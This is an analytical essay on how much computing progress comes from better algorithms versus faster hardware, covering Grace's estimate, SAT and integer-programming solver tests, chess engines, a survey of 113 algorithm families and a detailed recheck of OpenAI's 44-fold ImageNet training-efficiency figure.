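For machine learning, Grace had accuracy scores but little information about the computers that produced them. The best programs for parsing sentences went from 60–77% accuracy in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to about 93% by 2008. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told a colleague of hers that this pattern was typical, with simple methods giving a decent baseline, moderate work adding a notable improvement, and each further gain taking a great deal of effort.

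More training data also raised the scores. In two studies of speech transcription, errors fell by a fixed amount each time the data grew by a given factor. Without figures for data and computation, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods.

Grace was writing just after AlexNet had broken this pattern of slow progress. She quotes an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who said the field was "stunned" that Hinton's team got 15% error when everyone else got 25%. LeCun described the method as his own older type of network with a few tricks. He credited its success to a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, which let the team train a model in about a week. By his account, much of the most important advance of the period came from using hardware better, which is hard to classify as either hardware or algorithmic progress, as Grace's division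 requires.

### Checking the 50 to 100 percent

Overall, Grace estimated that software gains had been 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, which means software accounted for between a third and a half of all progress.

Grace gives no formula for combining the domains, but one can compare each of them with hardware that doubles in speed every two years. In the satisfiability competitions, solving times fell to 0.65 of their earlier level over two years. That is 62% of a halving (log 0.65 / log 0.5), compared with one full halving from hardware. The other rows of this table apply the same calculation to her figures.

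| Domain | Software progress | Share of hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, figure in her conclusion | 10% less time a year | 30% |
| Satisfiability, measured average | 19% less time a year | 62% |
| Chess, 60 points per doubling | 20 Elo a year | 67% |
| Go, 100 points per doubling and per stone | half a stone a year | 100% |
| Fusion simulations | read from a graph | about 100% |
| Integer programming | speed doubles every year | 200% |
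| Chess, 30 points per doubling | 35 Elo a year | 233% |
| Factoring and machine learning | unknown | unknown |

Grace's overall estimate fairly describes the middle of this table, but the two domains with the best measurements don't support it as a range. Integer programming is well above the range, and satisfiability is within or below it, depending on which of her figures one uses. The agreement between chess, Go and physics is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chess and Go figures depend on assumptions about hardware and the physics figure depends on a graph from a document arguing for funding.

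AI Impacts repeated the estimate "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017). It said that it hadn't recently examined the topic carefully and that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013.

Hardware and software gains are also hard to separate. On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson found it odd that huge chip companies and scattered programmers produce gains at such similar rates. He suggested that faster hardware might be driving both, either by letting researchers test more ideas or by making known but demanding algorithms practical. If so, some of the progress that the residual method attributes to software would not have happened without better machines. Hanson drew a testable prediction from this, that algorithms that run one step at a time should improve more slowly now that the hardware for them is improving more slowly.

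### Selection, measurable goals and effort

Grace warned that the problems people talk about may be the ones with unusually fast or slow progress. In a well-known example from 2010, US presidential science advisers claimed that algorithms had improved far more than processors. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* recounts their evidence, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Grace thought someone had very likely chosen this problem because it showed a large speedup.

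Her preference for competitions helps with this, but she didn't choose her domains at random either. One commenter on the LessWrong post about Grace's report thought she had picked them largely because the data was easy to get, "so as to start under the streetlight".

MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, a later and much broader survey, gives some idea of what such a choice can hide. It reports that, for large problems, 43% of the algorithm families it covered improved at least as fast as Moore's law. The other 57% improved more slowly, and the variation between families was enormous.

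Another bias arises because developers tend to improve what they can measure. It is easier to score speech recognition on a fixed set of recordings than to measure how many everyday situations it can handle. Grace therefore expected her figures to overestimate the progress people care about. Developers also want programs that are general and easy to maintain, which can make them slower, but she couldn't say how this affects the rate of improvement.

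Finally, Grace lacked data on effort, and this was hard to fix. Even when a chess program has a single author, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how many of the ideas came from others. One can perhaps assume that effort stays constant over a few years, but this is risky over longer periods. For example, US Department of Defense funding for biometrics, which includes face recognition, doubled from $377 million to $770 million between 2007 and 2011.

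## Later tests that ran old programs on new machines

Grace had to estimate how much chess and Go programs had gained from faster hardware. She suggested that someone could measure this by running historical programs on modern machines. Several researchers have since done so.

The most informative version of this test is a crossed design, in which an old program and a new program each run on both an old machine and a new one. The results show how much the new machine helps each program. Anyone who uses subtraction has to assume that these two gains are equal, but they may not be. A program written for modern machines can be far better than its predecessor on a new machine but hardly better on an old one, in which case no single number describes software's contribution.

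### Satisfiability

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new SAT solvers on both an old and a new machine. The old machine was a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the new one was a 2019 computer with a 3 GHz Xeon processor. They gave each program 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 instances, and counted how many it solved.

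| Program | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old program | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new program | 124 | 198 |

The old programs on the old machine solved 87 instances between them. Replacing only the machine raises this to 124, and so does replacing only the programs, so by this count two decades of hardware and two decades of software were worth exactly the same. (Taken one at a time, the new programs on the old machine did somewhat better than the old programs on the new one, with an average of 94 instances against 80.)

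Replacing both the program and the machine gives 198 instances, 111 more than at the start, although the separate gains add up to only 74. The other 37 needed a new program and a new machine together. Hardware gets a third of the credit if the machine changes first and two thirds if it changes last. Averaging the two orders gives hardware and software half each, but this is a convention for sharing the credit, and the 37 instances still depend on both changes.

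MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT competition, is the extreme case. On the new machine it solved the most instances of any program, 119 more than Grasp, which is 23 years older. On the old machine it solved only four more than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suspected MapleSat19's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

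They also tested a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the styles of different periods. These are useful because one person wrote them all, without tricks for particular hardware. The simplest tries values and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A later one also works out which choices caused the contradiction and records a new constraint that rules them out, a method called clause learning. The simple solver solved 6 instances on the 1999 machine and 4 on the 2019 machine. The clause-learning solver solved 31 and 98, which is 25 more on the old machine and 94 more on the new one.

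The tie at 124 depends on the choice of instances. Fichte and colleagues wanted a set that was neither hopeless for old programs and machines nor trivial for new ones. They rejected the recent competition instances because some were too large for the old machine, and including them would have worsened the new programs' results on it. They could also test only old programs that had survived, and they compared looking for them to digging through a burnt library. The source code of siege, for example, seems to be lost.

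*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) used only one machine, from 2016, but tested many more programs. It ran most of the competition winners since 2002, and a few older programs dating back to 1992, on six sets of competition instances. With minor exceptions, newer programs solved more instances on every set. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when programs began to simplify the formula before searching.

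Biere and colleagues were answering prominent researchers who said that SAT solving had had no major breakthrough in almost two decades. They admit that they all have a stake in the competition, as entrants or organisers, and that developers tune new programs on past instances. Using instances from 2002 and 2011 reduces the tuning problem, since nobody was likely to be tuning for the 2002 set twenty years later. Biere and colleagues also cite some evidence that the gains don't carry over everywhere. In a study that used SAT solvers as components of programs for a related optimisation problem, the winners from 2016 to 2020 beat the much older MiniSat on only two families of instances.

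### Linear and integer programming

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared three commercial solvers from 2000–2003 with five from 2017–2020. For each problem, it used the time of the fastest solver in each generation, because a customer with a hard problem can choose whichever solver works best on it.

One study measured hardware progress by running the same old version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern 3.6 GHz processor. On 33 linear programs, the new machine was 21 times as fast on average. In a second test, which used a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed in twenty years, it was 20 times as fast, or about 10 times when it was busy with other work. The study measured algorithmic progress by running old and new solvers on the modern machine. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear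 programs and 50 times as fast on integer programs.

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Total | Algorithms' share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 | 42% |
| Integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 57% |

The last column is log 9 / log 180 for linear programs and log 50 / log 1,000 for integer ones. These shares are close to a half, like Grace's, but they depend on what counts as hardware. At the pace of Moore's law, a factor of 20 is less than nine years of progress, and over twenty years transistor density would have grown about a thousandfold. The old programs couldn't use most of this growth, because they mostly ran on one processor core and manufacturers put many of the extra transistors into additional cores. On a log scale, the algorithmic gain for integer programs is 131% as large as the factor of 20, but it would be only 56% as large as a thousandfold hardware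 gain.

Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight threads, so the 50-fold speedup credited to algorithms also includes some gains from parallel hardware. If the extra cores made the new solvers twice as fast, for example, moving that factor of two from algorithms to hardware would lower the algorithms' share for integer programs from 57% to 47%.

This study also did not test every combination of solver and machine. Erdil and Besiroglu say it ran new solvers on old hardware too, but Koch and colleagues explain that no current versions run on the old 32-bit computers. Multiplying 20 by 50 therefore assumes that the new solvers gain as much from the new machine as the old ones did, and the MapleSat19 result is a good reason to doubt such assumptions.

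The factor of 50 also covers only problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours. Of the 240 problems in one standard collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even on the modern machine. The new solvers solved most of these in under ten minutes. Koch and colleagues refused to combine the speedup and the newly solved problems into one figure because they could have made it almost as large as they liked. Counting each failure as a run that took the full time limit gives a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Adding a penalty for failures can raise the speedup above 8,000.

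Faster hardware would have helped with few of the problems that the old solvers failed to solve. Allowing the solvers 24 hours instead of 2, which is much like running them on a machine twelve times as fast, let them solve only 14 more problems. According to Koch and colleagues, an unsolvable problem almost always becomes solvable because of better algorithms. Better algorithms and faster hardware then both reduce the time it takes to solve until it becomes easy, and after that only hardware helps.

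### A second look at the yearly doubling

A 50-fold speedup over twenty years is 22% a year, far below the near-doubling each year that Bixby found for 1991–2007. How failures are treated explains only a little of this gap, since even the 335-fold figure is only 34% a year.

Koch and colleagues also report a comparison by the mathematician Andrea Lodi that casts doubt on the earlier rate. Lodi compared versions 1.2 and 11 of CPLEX, the first and last in Bixby's test, on 1,734 problems and found a mean speedup of 67.9, where Bixby had found 29,500. Lodi's figure is certainly too low, because version 1.2 solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, and nobody knows how long the rest would have taken. Bixby avoided this problem by multiplying the gains between successive versions. His yearly doubling therefore depends on that multiplication, and Lodi's direct comparison confirms a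 speedup of only about 30% a year.

Progress probably also slowed. In other direct tests that Koch and colleagues cite, CPLEX became about 12 times as fast between 1997 and 2002, a period that includes the big release of 1998, but only 4.7 times as fast over the next ten years.

### Chess

Chess's long public rating lists were little help here. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a search of one major list found no old program running on a modern machine. The list included the 1997 program Fritz 5.32, but only on hardware of its own time.

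*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches to measure software progress. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computation the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old program needs to keep up. For example, if the new program could win with a hundredth of the old hardware, and the old program needed 10,000 times the new hardware, software progress would be a factor of 100 by the first match and 10,000 by the second. The first factor measures improvement at the job the old program was designed for, while the second also includes improvements that help only on bigger machines.

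In chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the old standard. It scales the speed of Stockfish 8, a recent program, down to that of older computers, and concludes that the program would have matched Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, on a 1997 PC. The PC programs of the time reached that level around 2006, so better software would have brought it forward by about nine years. An earlier version of the analysis estimated 15 years because it relied on published processor speeds instead of measuring how many positions Stockfish could examine per second. Scaling the speed down can't show problems like those MapleSat19 had on a real old machine.

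According to a rough estimate quoted in the forum thread *Software vs hardware* (2022), the best processor and Stockfish version of 2010 would have to run about 4,000 times as long to match the analysis produced by those of 2022. The estimate attributes a factor of 400 to software and 10 to hardware, so software accounts for 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The estimate comes informally from people who know the program well, and nobody in the thread presents it as a controlled test.

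Adamczewski (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the analysis held clock speed fixed and found hardware about twice as important as software in the history of chess programs, which would make software's share of the improvement about a third. Clock speed is only one part of hardware performance, since a newer chip can also do more work in each cycle. Estimates of software's share in chess range from about a third to almost three quarters. They also cover different periods and levels of play, so averaging them would mean little.

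### A survey of 113 problems

All these tests concern problems that many people have worked on for decades. Sherry and Thompson looked at a much wider range of problems. They searched 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers and found 113 algorithm families, each made up of the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as progress if it needed fewer steps in the worst case as the problem grows, and compared the gains with the measured improvement of processors since 1978.

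| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% a year |

About half of the families hardly improved. For some of these, the first methods may have been the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the old method's number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem and someone found a method whose steps grew much more slowly. This happened in 1971 for one way of organising data for searching, and a second discovery that year gave the best method known today. Such improvements are large and rare, whereas hardware improved fairly smoothly.

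The version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, covers 128 families instead of 113, and its results are almost the same. In it, 13% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, and 17%, 30% and 45% improved faster than hardware at the three problem sizes.

Sherry and Thompson warn that a handful of case studies is unlikely to represent algorithms in general. Grace found progress in all six of her domains. If half of all problems see almost no progress, six problems picked at random would all show progress only about 1 time in 64. Her estimate that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains is better read as describing problems that attract competitions, customers and measurement.

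The survey can't replace Grace's estimate, though. SAT solvers still need exponential time in the worst case, so the survey's measure would miss almost everything that Fichte and colleagues found. The survey also leaves out approximate methods, including neural networks.

### Hanson's puzzle

On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson favoured the idea that better hardware drives better algorithms, after considering three other explanations for their similar rates of progress. The first was that both are digital technologies, which people can analyse formally, but plenty of other digital technologies improve more slowly. The second was that engineers in both fields use software tools, but they don't usually give those tools much of the credit. The third was that better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, but this wasn't the story he had heard.

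Hanson thought that, if he was right, governments should subsidise hardware research ahead of algorithm research, since the algorithms would follow anyway. He also thought that huge gains from self-improving software would then be less likely.

The crossed SAT test gives some support to his suggestion that faster machines make demanding methods practical, because a third of the total gain appeared only when new programs ran on a new machine. But the new programs solved 37 more instances than the old ones on the 1999 machine, so some of the new methods worked without faster machines. Researchers may still have needed faster machines to find those methods. Testing finished programs can't show whether they did, because it leaves out the computing time researchers spent on failed ideas.

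The record in integer programming is ambiguous evidence for Hanson's prediction that progress in step-by-step algorithms would slow. Progress was slower after 2002 than in the five years before, as he would expect, but those five years included a one-off gain from applying a thirty-year backlog of mathematics. Koch and colleagues wrote that hardware had mostly stopped making solvers faster, while each solver release still brought significant algorithmic gains.

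There may also be less of a coincidence to explain than Hanson thought. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, algorithm families don't cluster around the rate of hardware improvement. The two large groups are problems with almost no progress and problems where progress was vastly faster than hardware. Rates close to hardware's are common among the problems Grace and Hanson looked at, but those were mostly problems where somebody already had a reason to track progress.

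## OpenAI's 2020 study: how the 44-fold figure was obtained

A neural network has to learn from examples before it can be used, unlike solvers and chess programs, which are ready to run once written. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation AlexNet and fifteen later networks needed to learn to perform at AlexNet's level.

The networks differ in their architecture, meaning how many layers they have, how large the layers are and how they connect. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights and passes the results on. During training, the program compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. One pass through all 1.28 million training pictures is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs because each adjustment is small.

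### Training to AlexNet's level

Hernandez and Brown gave their target as 79.1% top-5 accuracy, lower than the 83.0% reported in the original AlexNet paper. They retrained AlexNet with PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, and their run ended at 79.0%. The 79.1% target is PyTorch's own figure for AlexNet.

Part of the gap to 83.0% may come from the test. Hernandez and Brown showed each network a single square from the middle of every test picture, while some papers average a network's answers over many squares from the same picture. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, report that using 144 squares instead of one reduced a network's top-5 error from 7.8% to 5.8%. Hernandez and Brown tested the later networks they trained in the same way as AlexNet, which is what matters for the comparison.

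The OpenAI researchers mostly used PyTorch's example networks and suggested settings, with very little tuning. Each network trained on 256 pictures at a time for up to 90 epochs. The main setting that varied between networks was the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. It started at 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG, two designs from 2014, and at 0.1 for most others. For every network except AlexNet, the researchers also lowered the rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops, which considerably reduced the measured training compute for many of the later networks.

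The copies were reasonably faithful. GoogLeNet reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with a published 89.9%, and ResNet-50, a well-known design from 2015, reached 92.8%, compared with 93.3%. For each network, Hernandez and Brown found the first epoch at which it matched AlexNet and counted only the compute used up to that point, so these final scores don't affect the calculation.

EfficientNet, the network behind the final figure, was trained with Tan and Le's (2019) own recipe rather than the uniform settings. The recipe used a different rule for adjusting the weights and automatically altered the training pictures. Tan gave Hernandez and Brown the relevant points from the training records. He also ran an experiment that shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, from five epochs to one. With this change, EfficientNet reached AlexNet's level after 4 epochs.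 The 44-fold figure therefore compares AlexNet under standard settings with EfficientNet under settings that its designers had chosen for it.

Hernandez and Brown based the trend only on those of the sixteen networks that needed less computation than every earlier network to match AlexNet's accuracy. A new design that needs more doesn't raise the computation required, because anyone can still use an older design. ResNet-50, for example, needed less than half of AlexNet's computation, but GoogLeNet, which came out fifteen months earlier, needed less than a quarter, so ResNet-50 doesn't affect the trend.

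### The arithmetic

The totals in the study's appendix follow from a simple formula:

training operations = 3 × epochs × operations per picture × 1.28 million pictures

For AlexNet and for EfficientNet-b0, the smallest of Tan and Le's eight networks, this gives

AlexNet: 3 × 90 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million = 2.66 × 10^17

EfficientNet-b0: 3 × 4 × 0.39 billion × 1.28 million = 6.0 × 10^15

The first number divided by the second is 44.

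Rounding matters because 4 is a small number of epochs. EfficientNet crossed the threshold during its fourth epoch. If it crossed at the very start of that epoch, the factor should be 59 instead of 44, and if it had needed a fifth epoch, the method would have given 36.

The factor of 3 is there because the operations per picture cover only the forward pass, in which the network produces its answer. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counted the operations in a simple network and found that the backward pass took twice as many as the forward pass in every layer except the first. So the two passes together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone.

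The appendix contains two mistakes. The printed formula leaves out the 3, although the totals in the table include it. The totals are also labeled with the wrong unit, "teraflop/s-days". One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 operations. In that unit, AlexNet's entry of 266 would be 86 times too large. The entries make sense as multiples of 10^15 operations.

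The public record that accompanied the study, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (SOTA means "state of the art"), confirms this. It lists 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet, which are the two totals above divided by 8.64 × 10^16. Neither mistake affects the ratio of 44.

A similar slip probably did get into the record's entry for a second, higher threshold, the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50. OpenAI lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, the next size up, and gives the reduction as tenfold, but 17 divided by 0.75 is about 23. Hernandez and Brown report that EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs to reach this level, and Tan and Le report that it uses 0.70 billion operations per picture. Those figures give 2.2 teraflop/s-days with the factor of 3 and 0.74 without it, which is close to the listed 0.75. If the entry omits the factor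 of 3, the actual reduction was about eightfold.

The totals also depend on what counts as an operation. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, put AlexNet's training at 470 × 10^15 operations, while the 2020 study put it at 266 × 10^15. Most of the difference arises because the 2018 analysis counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, and the 2020 study counts them as one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also counts two, because chip makers usually do so when they state a chip's speed. Counting two roughly doubles every total but does not change the ratios between them.

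The 2018 analysis includes an independent check on AlexNet's total training operations. The original network trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, they performed about 500 × 10^15 operations, close to the 470 × 10^15 from the direct count.

### Five successive records

Five of the later networks set a new record for the least training computation. The table shows how much less each one needed than AlexNet, and how much of the reduction came from fewer epochs and how much from fewer operations per picture.

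| Network | Epochs | Operations per picture (billions) | Total (10^15) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per picture | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (June 2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (Sept 2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (April 2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (July 2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
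| ShuffleNet v2 (June 2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (May 2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's 0.38 means it needed 2.6 times as many operations per picture as AlexNet. It took less compute to train only because it matched AlexNet's accuracy in 8 epochs instead of 90. The two ShuffleNets, designed for phones, needed both fewer operations per picture and fewer epochs than AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0 needed almost three times as many operations per picture as ShuffleNet v2, but only a fifth of the epochs. On a logarithmic scale, fewer epochs account for 82% of the 44-fold gain, so the result depends heavily on AlexNet's 90 epochs.

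The intermediate factors are less certain than they appear in the table. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, reports that the network uses 1.5 billion operations per picture, rather than 2.00 billion. With that number, GoogLeNet's factor would be 5.8 instead of 4.3, but the final factor would still be 44.

Two later networks needed more computation than AlexNet to reach this accuracy, even though they took only 12 and 7 epochs. VGG-11, which took 12, used ten times as many operations per picture as AlexNet, for a total of 368 × 10^15 operations. Wide ResNet-50, which took 7, used 308 × 10^15. When fully trained, VGG-11 is more accurate than AlexNet, at 86.8% against 79.0%. But in Hernandez and Brown's comparison of training runs, it used more computation than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy AlexNet could reach. VGG-11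 was therefore a step backwards in training efficiency, although a researcher who looked only at record accuracies would count it as progress.

### Which ideas deserve the credit

Hernandez and Brown credit five ideas for the gain: sparse connections, batch normalisation, residual connections, architecture search and choosing a suitable size for the network. The proper way to test such claims is an ablation, in which researchers remove one idea at a time from a successful network, keep its size constant and measure how much more computation training takes. Hernandez and Brown ran a few ablations but otherwise relied on less direct evidence, such as what each network's designers credited. They warned that designers have an incentive to emphasise what is new in their work.

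In a dense layer, every output depends on every input. A sparse layer omits many of these connections and the multiplications they require. *ShuffleNet* (2017) divides a layer's channels, which are its separate feature maps, into groups, and computes each output from only the inputs in its own group. Turning 240 channels into 240 new ones takes 240 × 240 = 57,600 multiplications at each point in the picture with a dense layer, but 3 × 80 × 80 = 19,200 with three groups of 80. Stacking several such layers would keep information within each group, so ShuffleNet reorders the channels between layers.

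Hernandez and Brown think it reasonable to credit sparsity with at least a factor of 4.3. This is GoogLeNet's whole gain over AlexNet, and GoogLeNet's designers, Szegedy and colleagues, described sparsity as their inspiration. The split in the table makes this credit doubtful, because leaving out connections saves operations per picture, but GoogLeNet used more operations per picture than AlexNet. Perhaps the savings made a deeper network practical, which then learned faster, but nobody tested this. Szegedy and colleagues themselves called it "still questionable" whether the quality of their design came from the principles behind it.

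**Batch normalisation** rescales the numbers inside a network during training. For each batch of pictures, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Ioffe and Szegedy explain that without it, every change to the early layers alters the range of numbers that the later layers receive, so they have to keep readjusting. With a steadier range, the weights can change more at each step.

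Batch normalisation alone saved less than the 14-fold figure that Hernandez and Brown cite. In Ioffe and Szegedy's experiment, the original network took 31.0 million training steps to reach its best accuracy. Adding only batch normalisation reduced this to 13.3 million, a factor of 2.3. The 14-fold saving came from a version that took 2.1 million steps, which also had a fivefold higher learning rate and several other changes. Batch normalisation deserves some credit for the higher rate, because the original network broke down when Ioffe and Szegedy trained it at that rate. Hernandez and Brown also tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, and it didn't learn. This suggests that ShuffleNet depends on the method, but doesn't measure the saving.

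**Residual connections.** A residual connection adds the input of one or more layers to their output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) proposed them because the accuracy of very deep networks levelled off and then fell as researchers added layers. The simplest ones add no weights. Both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use residual connections, but Hernandez and Brown don't separately estimate how much compute they save.

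**Architecture search.** Tan and Le used a program to search through possible designs and score each one by

accuracy × (operations per picture / 400 million)^(−0.07)

Doubling the operations lowers this score by about 5%, so a design with twice as many operations needs accuracy at least 5% higher, in relative terms, to score better. Hernandez and Brown link the search to EfficientNet's 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet v2. But Tan and Le credit their results to better architecture, better scaling and customised training settings. The 1.8-fold gain came entirely from needing fewer epochs, so the training settings could explain much of it.

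A network built for high accuracy is larger than a modest target requires. To see how much this matters, Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, reducing its depth by a factor of 1.4, its width by 1.2 and the resolution of its input images by 1.3. The computation in a layer grows with the square of its width and the square of the resolution, so these changes reduce the operations per image by a factor of about 3.4. The total compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of only 2.1, which implies that the smaller network needed more epochs.

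That is slightly less training compute than GoogLeNet needed, so the shrunken ResNet would have set a record in 2015. The trend therefore depends partly on which network sizes researchers happened to publish.

The gains credited to each improvement also overlap. The factors for batch normalisation (14), sparsity (4.3), resizing (2.1) and EfficientNet (1.8) multiply to about 230, five times the total gain, even without residual connections. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. Their list is a plausible account of what improved between 2012 and 2019, but the separate factors are not a sound basis for dividing up the 44-fold gain.

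### The rate and Moore's law

The dates in OpenAI's public record run from 1 June 2012 to 28 May 2019, which is almost exactly seven years. From these endpoints alone, the halving time is 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 without explaining how they calculated it. A straight line through all six networks on a logarithmic scale gives about 15.8 months, so they may have fitted a line and rounded the result. (One of their tables gives the period as six years, which must be a slip, since it would mean a halving every 13 months.)

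The rate doesn't depend much on EfficientNet, despite its unusual training settings. If the record stopped at ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018, the halving time would be 15.8 months, and if it stopped at MobileNet in April 2017, it would be about 17. Progress was uneven within the seven years. The compute required fell by almost half in the eleven weeks between MobileNet and ShuffleNet, and by only a sixth in the following year. Hernandez and Brown say most researchers found the gains surprisingly regular, but five improvements are too few to show much about regularity.

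OpenAI planned to keep the record updated and invited other researchers to submit networks that needed less compute to train. A January 2025 copy of the record's details shows that OpenAI last changed the record in June 2020, with EfficientNet as the latest entry. The 16-month rate therefore covers only 2012 to 2019.

Hernandez and Brown compare the 44-fold gain with the 11-fold gain from Moore's law over the same seven years. The 44 is a ratio of operation counts, which faster chips don't change, so it doesn't include the hardware gain and the two multiply.

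Suppose training a network to AlexNet's level cost $1,000 in 2012. With a 44th of the operations, it would cost about $23 at 2012 prices. If each operation also costs an 11th as much, the price falls to about $2, a combined gain of 484-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of that gain.

The 11-fold figure for hardware is less solid than the 44-fold figure for algorithms because OpenAI calculated it from a rule of thumb, Moore's law, rather than measuring it. A footnote defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years in the number of operations a dollar buys, and adds that this trend had recently slowed. If hardware improved less than 11-fold over the seven years, algorithms account for more than 61% of the progress.

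## What the ImageNet figure leaves out

The 44-fold figure compares the number of operations in one training run of AlexNet and one of EfficientNet. A different set-up would have changed the figure. It leaves out the work that led up to those runs and the time they took on a real chip. It also starts in 2012, so it misses the earlier progress that made AlexNet possible.

### Choices inside the measurement

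Hernandez and Brown found that AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, or 99.6% of its final accuracy, after 62 of its 90 training epochs. If its designers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold (44 × 62/90). The extra training therefore raises the measured gain, but it has less effect on the halving time, which would have been 17.1 months instead of 15.4.

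The learning-rate schedule also makes the later networks look more efficient. Hernandez and Brown kept AlexNet's original schedule, which divided the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. When they trained later networks with sudden drops, many reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, right after the first drop. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

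The smooth schedule is defensible as a better method that later researchers were free to use, but it would probably do little for AlexNet, which must reach its own final accuracy and does so only near the end of training. A stronger network passes that level earlier in training, so its early progress matters much more. GoogLeNet needed 8 epochs with the smooth schedule. If it had needed 31, its 4.3-fold gain over AlexNet would have shrunk to about 1.1. The 44-fold figure is less affected, because EfficientNet's designers trained it with their own recipe.

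The retrained AlexNet scored 79.0%, compared with the published 83.0%. A lower target raises the factor, because later networks reach it sooner while AlexNet's training is still counted as 90 epochs. The size of this effect is unknown.

Two other choices lower the factor. Hernandez and Brown believe their AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original, which makes it a stronger baseline than researchers had in 2012. They also report very little tuning to help the later networks reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, apart from the smoother schedule and EfficientNet's shortened warm-up. Designers usually tune for the best final accuracy, so more tuning for the lower target could only have increased the gain.

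### Work before the final run

Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of each finished network. Some inventions make networks easier to train, so researchers waste fewer runs looking for settings that work, and the count misses this saving. It also misses the cost of the architecture search behind EfficientNet, whose four epochs followed a great deal of computation that doesn't appear in the 44. (This is a one-off cost, since anyone can now use the design without repeating the search.)

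*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives an idea of how much computing a search for better algorithms can take. The AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents spend two weeks looking for a better way to train a small language model. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The best result cut the training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. At the average of 1.4 chip-hours per run, somebody would have to train the model about 500,000 times to save as much chip time as the search used. The search is worth the money only if the new method also helps with other, larger models.

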